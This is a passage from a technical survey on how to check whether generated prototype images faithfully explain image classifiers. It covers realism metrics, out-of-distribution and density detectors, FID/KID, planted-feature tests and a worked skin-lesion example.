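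Confidence is a poor guide to whether a medical professional has read a generated image correctly. Mohr, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 42 medical students and doctors in *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*. When a set mixed real and generated X-rays, participants diagnosed the generated ones less accurately and less confidently than the real ones. But participants who were more confident on average were not more accurate. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was −0.03 before they knew that some images were generated and 0.02 afterwards.

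In another task, participants had to tell which of two X-rays was real. The overall correlation between confidence and accuracy was again close to zero, but it varied with the medical conditions shown. For one pairing of pneumonia with fluid around the lungs, it was −0.50, meaning that more confident participants tended to be less accurate.

Mohr and colleagues also asked participants to plan further tests and treatment, then revealed whether the X-ray was real. Participants changed more of their choices after learning that an image was generated than after learning that it was real, so knowing where a picture comes from can affect what professionals do with it. The X-rays were teaching material and did not explain any classifier, so it's unclear from this study whether doctors would be more careful with a prototype if they were told it was generated.

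### An experiment that would separate realism from faithfulness

No experiment seems to vary how realistic a prototype looks while keeping its faithfulness constant. The existing comparisons change several things at once. Real photos are more realistic than the standard synthetic images, but they are also easier to read and contain different information. The two kinds of retinal image differ both in realism and in how much of the picture a generator produced.

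A suitable experiment could use one picture with two classifiers, one trained to rely on a watermark when it recognizes horses and the other trained to ignore watermarks. Researchers would confirm the difference by adding watermarks to real photos and removing them. The same picture of a horse with a watermark would then be a faithful prototype for the first classifier and a misleading one for the second. The researchers would also make a crude version of the picture that shows the horse and the watermark just as clearly.

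Some participants would each learn about one classifier from one version of the picture, while others would see real photos or no picture. Everyone would then predict how the classifier labels new photos with and without watermarks and say how confident they are. They could also answer "I can't tell", which would distinguish people who don't know from people who have the wrong idea. A further group should name what they see in both versions, to check that the crude one isn't just harder to read.

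If realism itself misleads people, they should make more confident errors about the second classifier with the realistic version than with the crude one. Equal numbers of confident errors would mean that the irrelevant feature is the problem. Detecting a rise in such errors from 20% to 30% of participants would take about 290 people per group with one answer each, or fewer people with several answers each. The experiment would also need more than one feature, because people may have particular expectations about watermarks.

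A study with doctors should include a feature that they already expect the classifier to use. A realistic lesion in a prototype confirms what an ophthalmologist would assume anyway, so a false belief that the classifier uses the lesion is probably harder to notice than a false belief that it uses a watermark.

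## Checks of a prototype's plausibility and what each can miss

Users often can't tell when a prototype misleads them, so someone should check it before they see it. Most available checks compare the prototype with real data. These checks can give evidence that it could be a real input, but a plausible prototype may still misrepresent the classifier. To find out what the classifier relies on, researchers have to change the classifier, the search or the photographs and record the effect.

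### Comparing the prototype with the nearest real photos

The simplest check finds the real photo closest to the prototype. In pixel space, closeness is usually measured by the root-mean-square difference between pixel values, which agrees poorly with what people see. For example, if a picture of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes (black is 0, white is 1) is shifted sideways by one stripe, every pixel value changes by 1, so the distance from the original is 1. A uniform mid-grey picture is only 0.5 away. The check therefore favors grey and blurry prototypes over detailed ones. It still works well for detecting when a generator has copied a training photo, because the distance is then close to zero.

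Distances between feature vectors, taken from a layer of some network, depend less on exact pixel positions. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) uses them for a realism score that applies to a single picture:

$$R = \max_r \frac{\lVert \phi_r - \text{NN}_k(\phi_r) \rVert}{\lVert \phi_g - \phi_r \rVert}$$

Here $\phi_g$ is the feature vector of the generated picture, $\phi_r$ is that of a real photo, and $\text{NN}_k(\phi_r)$ is that photo's $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other real photos. If the neighbour is 10 units from the real photo and the generated picture is 8 units from it, the ratio is 1.25. A score of 1 or more means the generated picture is at least as close to some real photo as that photo's $k$-th neighbour is. When the researchers scored 1,000 generated images per class, the highest-scoring images mostly showed clear objects and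 the lowest-scoring ones mostly showed badly distorted objects.

An unusual real photo can inflate this score. If its $k$-th neighbour is 40 units away, a picture 32 units from it also scores 1.25, although the picture may resemble nothing in the data. The method therefore discards the half of the real photos whose $k$-th neighbours are farthest away. But this can remove every photo of a rare kind, and a prototype of that kind would then score too low.

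The result also depends on which network's features the check uses. The classifier's features are a poor choice if used alone, because the search optimized the picture through them. Features from another recognition network are more independent, but training for recognition teaches a network to ignore differences in texture and sharpness that people notice, as *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) points out. Using several networks with different training is safer, as is looking at the nearest photos as well as the score. If the nearest photos show different objects in each feature space, the prototype probably doesn't belong with any of them.

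Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, compare the classifier's decisions rather than the pictures themselves. For every training photo, they estimate how much each internal feature contributed to the label, then group these lists of contributions into clusters. Comparing a new photo's list with its cluster shows which features the classifier used more or less than usual. For one flamingo, the classifier relied more than usual on water and less on the red colour. They developed the method for real photos, but it could also reveal a generated prototype that gets its high logit in an unusual way. The method depends on accurate estimates of the contributions and does not assess parts of the picture that the classifier ignores.

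### Density models

A density model should in principle give low values to pictures unlike its training data, so that a user could reject any prototype below some threshold. But some models prefer house numbers to the photos they were trained on, and Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, measured by how much. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and recorded how many bits it needed per colour value, where fewer bits mean a higher density:

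| Pictures | Average bits per value |
| --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, training photos | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test photos | 3.464 |
| House numbers, never used in training | 2.389 |

Each picture has 3,072 colour values, so the gap between the test photos and the house numbers comes to about 3,300 bits. On average, a house number has a density roughly $10^{994}$ times higher than a photo like those the model was trained on. A density threshold that accepts the test photos will therefore accept nearly all the house numbers too. VAE and PixelCNN models also gave the house numbers higher densities. This doesn't happen for every pair of datasets. For example, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photos higher densities than house numbers.

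One cause is that some pictures, such as those with low contrast, vary less than the training data and so lie closer to the point where the density is highest.

The typicality test that Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2019 detected the unfamiliar data in several of the difficult cases. But it reduces a picture to one number, and very different pictures can share a typical value. Other fixes correct for how compressible a picture is or compare two density models. Work on the problem continues, for example in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026). For now, a very high or very low density is a reason to look more closely at a prototype, and an ordinary density is weak evidence that the prototype is plausible.

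### Detectors for unfamiliar and manipulated inputs

An out-of-distribution detector is meant to flag inputs from a different source than the training data. The most common kind flags an input when the classifier's highest class probability is low. This check is useless for prototypes made by activation maximization, because the search has already raised that probability.

Another common kind uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each feature normally varies:

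$$D(x) = \min_c \, (h(x) - \mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

The vector $h(x)$ holds the picture's features in a late layer, $\mu_c$ is their average for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance. A large value means that the picture's features are far from those of every class.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no detector built on a classifier can be relied on for this purpose, because the classifier only learned to tell its own classes apart. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The detector ranked a random dog as more unusual than a random photo of the classes it was trained on only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats. With ImageNet classifiers, even a detector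 trained on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs could not fully separate the two in difficult cases.

This is a serious failure if the aim is to decide whether a prototype could be a real photo. It matters less if the aim is to find out whether the classifier treats the prototype like a real photo, since features that overlap completely with those of real photos lead to the same kinds of output from that layer on. Path similarity extends the comparison to every layer.

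Another useful check is to compare the target's activation for the prototype with its range for real inputs, but an activation above that range doesn't distinguish an uninformative picture from a useful one. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, a channel that normally reached 3 to 5 rose to 14.3 for a muddle of eyes, paws and fur. But another feature, normally at most 3 to 4, rose to 10.6 for a picture of diagonal strokes that matched the composition of real examples.

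Adversarial detectors look for tiny changes that alter the label without altering what a person sees. Some test whether the label stays the same after slight blurring or compression. These detectors can catch pictures that pass an ordinary closeness check. Chowdhury and colleagues found that penalizing the distance between a counterfactual and its source photo led their generator to add invisible noise. The pictures stayed close to the original, and the classifier gave them the new label. A detector for such noise misses visible, stable features that the generator added for no reason.

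An example that passes both an out-of-distribution detector and an adversarial detector is sometimes called distributionally valid, a term from 2023 work on contrastive examples, which show why an input got one label and not another. Passing both is better than passing only one, but only if the search that produced the example did not use the same detectors, because a search with a detector's score in its objective will find whatever that detector misses.

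### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder trained on real photos should reconstruct similar photos well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error is evidence against a prototype. But a small error is only weak evidence that the prototype is realistic. For example, if all the data lie between (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the diagonal line through them, an autoencoder that stores only the position along that line reconstructs (100, 100) perfectly, even though that point is far from all the data.

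Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, found the same problem with handwritten digits. They trained an autoencoder with a two-number code on 4s, 5s and 7s, then decoded a code outside the range of those for the training images. The resulting picture resembled none of the three digits, but its reconstruction error was 0.014, compared with at least 8.47 for the training images. In a network trained on 0s and 1s, a mixture of the two digits had an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for real digits.

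These failures are especially relevant to generated prototypes because they are also decoded from codes chosen by a search. If the same decoder draws the prototype and then reconstructs it, a low error may only mean that the decoder can repeat its own output. A separate autoencoder is a fairer test, though it can also have blind spots. Whether such blind spots appeared depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and some came and went during training. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching an autoencoder for such failures before relying on it. According to *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026), the conditions under which these detectors are reliable are still insufficiently understood.

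### Why FID and KID can't judge a single prototype

The best-known measures of realism compare two *sets* of pictures. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) usually takes 2,048 features per picture from the classifier Inception-v3. With $\mu$ for their mean and $\Sigma$ for their covariance, it is

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}(\Sigma_r) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma_g) - 2\,\text{Tr}\big[ (\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2} \big]$$

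The subscript $r$ stands for real pictures and $g$ for generated ones, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A single prototype with features $\phi$ has no spread, so $\Sigma_g = 0$ and the formula reduces to

$$\lVert \mu_r - \phi \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}(\Sigma_r)$$

Only the first term varies between pictures, and it is smallest for a picture whose features equal the average, such as a half-open umbrella in a class of open and folded ones. For a real photo drawn at random, the first term averages $\text{Tr}(\Sigma_r)$, so the photo gets about twice the score of the picture with average features. Lower scores are better, so that picture outranks nearly any real photo.

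Even a few hundred prototypes are too few. *MIND* (2026) notes that the covariance estimate is incomplete unless there are more pictures than features, which is why researchers usually generate 10,000 or 50,000. But *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) cites a constructed example in which estimates from 50,000 samples still consistently ranked two distributions in the wrong order.

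The kernel inception distance (KID) avoids this bias. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) introduced it with the kernel

$$k(a, b) = \left( \frac{a^{\top} b}{d} + 1 \right)^3$$

in which $a$ and $b$ are feature vectors of length $d$. For $m$ generated pictures $a_i$ and $n$ real ones $b_j$, the standard estimate is

$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} k(a_i, a_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} k(b_i, b_j) - \frac{2}{mn} \sum_{i,j} k(a_i, b_j)$$

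The estimate is correct on average at any sample size, but noisy when the sample is small. With one prototype, $m - 1$ is zero, so the estimate is undefined.

A good score for a large set can also overstate how realistic the pictures are. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) reports that ImageNet's validation photos have an FID of 1.68 when compared with its training photos, while many recent generators score about 1.5 or lower. By that measure, the generated pictures are more realistic than real ones. When the researchers averaged the comparison over six networks, the generators scored clearly worse than the validation photos.

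*A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance* (2025) compared 24 generative models for retinal images. The distance measures ranked the models in much the same order, but that order did not match how useful the images were for later tasks. Agreement between several such measures is therefore not independent confirmation. *Position* (2025) tested measures of realism and variety against simple sanity checks, and every measure failed many of them.

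### Review by people who know the subject

Specialists can recognize errors that no general-purpose network has learned to notice, such as a blood vessel that ends nowhere. They will be more useful if they see the prototype mixed with real images, without knowing which is which, and have to point out anything that couldn't occur. Such reviews are expensive and prone to bias, as *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) says of user studies in general.

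Even specialists could hardly tell the best generated retinal images from real ones, and they can't tell from a picture whether the classifier relies on a lesion.

### Planting a feature and looking for it

Researchers can test whether a search shows what a classifier relies on by training a classifier to rely on features they have chosen. Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 such features, called trojans, in an ImageNet classifier (*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, 2023). Four were small patches, such as a smiley that made the classifier label an image "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin. The other four were ordinary objects, which they planted by relabelling photos that already contained them, so that the classifier could label a photo "cicada" because it contained a fork.

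They then applied nine methods that synthesize features without using any photos that contain the trigger. For each method, 100 people saw its pictures and tried to pick the planted feature from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and people averaged 50% or less with every method. The standard kind of feature visualization was among the worst, and no method worked for the styles. People did best when they saw the pictures from all nine methods together, though not by a statistically significant margin.

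These results are discouraging because planted features tend to be easier to find than natural ones. The network usually associates them very strongly with the label, and the patches and styles worked in 82% to 100% of photos. A search that misses such a feature will probably miss subtler ones too. However, most of the methods produced patches to insert into photos, not whole prototypes, and 12 features are a small sample.

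The test needs a control in which the same feature appears in the training data but has no connection with the label. The 2016 experiment with altered classes had no such case. Without one, a generator that draws rulers in every picture would seem to detect rulers perfectly. By Bayes' rule, seeing the feature in a prototype changes the odds that the classifier relies on it as follows:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{shown} \mid \text{classifier relies on it})}{P(\text{shown} \mid \text{classifier ignores it})}$$

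Suppose the initial probability that a classifier relies on a feature is 20%. If prototypes show the feature for 80% of the classifiers that rely on it and 10% of those that ignore it, seeing it in a prototype raises the probability to 67%. If the figures are 80% and 70%, the probability rises only to 22%, although the method finds planted features equally often in both cases.

### Repeating the search

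Another test that takes little compute is to rerun the search from different random starting points. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* used five for each feature. Some features produced a human figure every time, while others produced noise that changed with the starting point. A detail that appears in only one run of five is unlikely to be essential to the classifier. But a detail that appears in every run may not be essential either, because a generator strongly biased toward grass will draw it from any starting point. Variation between runs can also be legitimate, since a class may contain several kinds of object.

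A user could learn more by repeating the search with three different priors: a penalty on pixels, a generator trained on different data and a text-to-image model. Casper and colleagues recommend combining tools because each restricts the possible pictures in its own way. If a ruler appears with all three priors, no single generator can be responsible for it. But two generators trained on similar photos may tend to add the same details, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between a generator and a search in pixel space.

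### Testing the suggestion on real photos

The most direct test of a prototype is to turn what it suggests into a prediction about real photos. The user should write down the prediction in advance and test it on photos that were not used to make the prototype. The test of mortarboards with and without faces followed this pattern, but the two groups of photos could also have differed in other ways. Comparing each photo with a copy in which only the suggested feature has changed avoids much of that problem.

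Suppose that adding the feature to 100 photos changes 12 labels in the predicted direction and 2 in the other. If the feature had no effect, a label would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time, so even 100 photos can provide fairly good evidence of an effect.

Pasting in a ruler can introduce an error, because it also adds sharp edges and hides some skin. A useful control is to paste in something of the same size and contrast that the prototype doesn't suggest. Unedited photographs help too. The clusters that Dreyer and colleagues found in ImageNet included dogs with tennis balls and cats in cartons, and it is easy to photograph a dog with and without the ball.

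A synthetic feature may also affect the classifier through a pattern that people don't notice. To check for this, Casper and colleagues look for real image patches that activate the network similarly. They paste these patches into other photos and keep the ones that change the label most reliably. If patches of real rulers have the same effect as the synthetic marks, the classifier is much more likely to be responding to rulers.

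For classifiers with built-in prototypes, the user should also check which class each prototype counts towards and how removing it changes the predicted labels. The entropy score can't replace these checks, because it only measures how concentrated a prototype's weights are.

| Check | Off the manifold | Shaped by the generator | Look and role in conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest photos, pixels | Poor, favors blur | Finds copied photos | No |
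| Nearest photos, several feature spaces | Often | No | No |
| Density or typicality | Sometimes | No | No |
| Out-of-distribution detector | Sometimes | No | No |
| Adversarial detector | Tiny changes only | No | Tiny changes only |
| Reconstruction error | Sometimes, weak for decoded pictures | No | No |
| FID and KID | Large sets only | No | No |
| Expert review | Visible errors | Seldom | No |
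| Planted feature with a control | No | Yes, for the method as a whole | Partly |
| Different starting points | No | Accidental details only | No |
| Different priors | Seldom | Often | No |
| Prediction on real photos | No | Yes, for the features tested | Yes, for the features tested |

### Why researchers still judge by eye

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) evaluated its pictures by eye because there is still no accepted measure of how well people can interpret them. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) proposes three automatic scores for feature visualizations: the distance to the nearest photos of the class, the FID, and how well the pictures transfer to other classifiers. It calls them a first attempt at systematic evaluation and says none is sufficient alone. Its comparison leaves out methods with learned priors, so it doesn't cover the most photorealistic prototypes.

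Testing whether a prototype transfers to other classifiers can penalize a faithful one. If one classifier relies on rulers in the images and the others don't, an accurate prototype of the first will transfer badly.

Realism scores are also hard to compare when one method activates the target more strongly than another. In a simulation by Zhou and colleagues, the same method moved 15% of the total probability away from the natural distribution at an average activation of 5, and 51% at 7. A fair benchmark would therefore compare methods at equal activation. Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 mostly improve the measurement of realism. None seems to combine it with planted features, controls and predictions about real photos, so the slower tests are still needed.

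### A worked example

In this invented example, a classifier labels photos of skin lesions "malignant" or "benign". Doctors often placed a ruler beside lesions that worried them, and the classifier has learned to rely on the ruler marks. Its users don't know this. Their first prototype of "malignant" shows a dark lesion with an irregular edge and no ruler.

1. The users compare the prototype with held-out photos in three feature spaces. They would reject it if its realism score were lower than that of 95% of real photos in any of them. It scores near the middle in all three and passes.
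2. They blur and compress the picture slightly. A collapse in the probability of "malignant" would lead them to reject it, but the probability only falls from 97% to 94%.
3. Five dermatologists look for the generated picture among nine real ones. If most of them found it and named an impossible detail, the users would reject it. Only one finds it, which is no better than guessing.
4. The users train two new classifiers. One learns from photos in which rulers appear only beside malignant lesions, the other from photos in which rulers appear at random. Edited photos confirm that only the first relies on them. The users would reject the method if the two classifiers' prototypes showed rulers about equally often. Both show them in 1 of 20 runs, because the generator's makers had removed every photo with a ruler from its training data. The users reject the method and the prototype with it, although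 the prototype passed every earlier check.
5. A new generator, trained on photos with and without rulers, shows the marks in 17 of 20 runs for the first test classifier and 4 of 20 for the second. For the original classifier, it shows them in 15 of 20. The users also run a search in pixel space, and would distrust the ruler if it appeared only with the generator. The pixel search produces rows of short parallel lines as well. The new prototypes go through the earlier checks and pass.
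6. The users paste a ruler into 200 held-out photos of benign lesions, and a plain strip of the same size into copies of the same photos. They would reject the suggestion if both had about the same effect. The ruler changes 46 labels to "malignant" and the strip changes 5.

The users now have good evidence that the classifier relies on rulers, but none that it relies on the irregular edge, which the new prototypes also show and dermatologists would expect it to use. To test that, they would have to smooth the edges of lesions in real photos without changing anything else, and reject the edge as an explanation if the classifier's output hardly changed.
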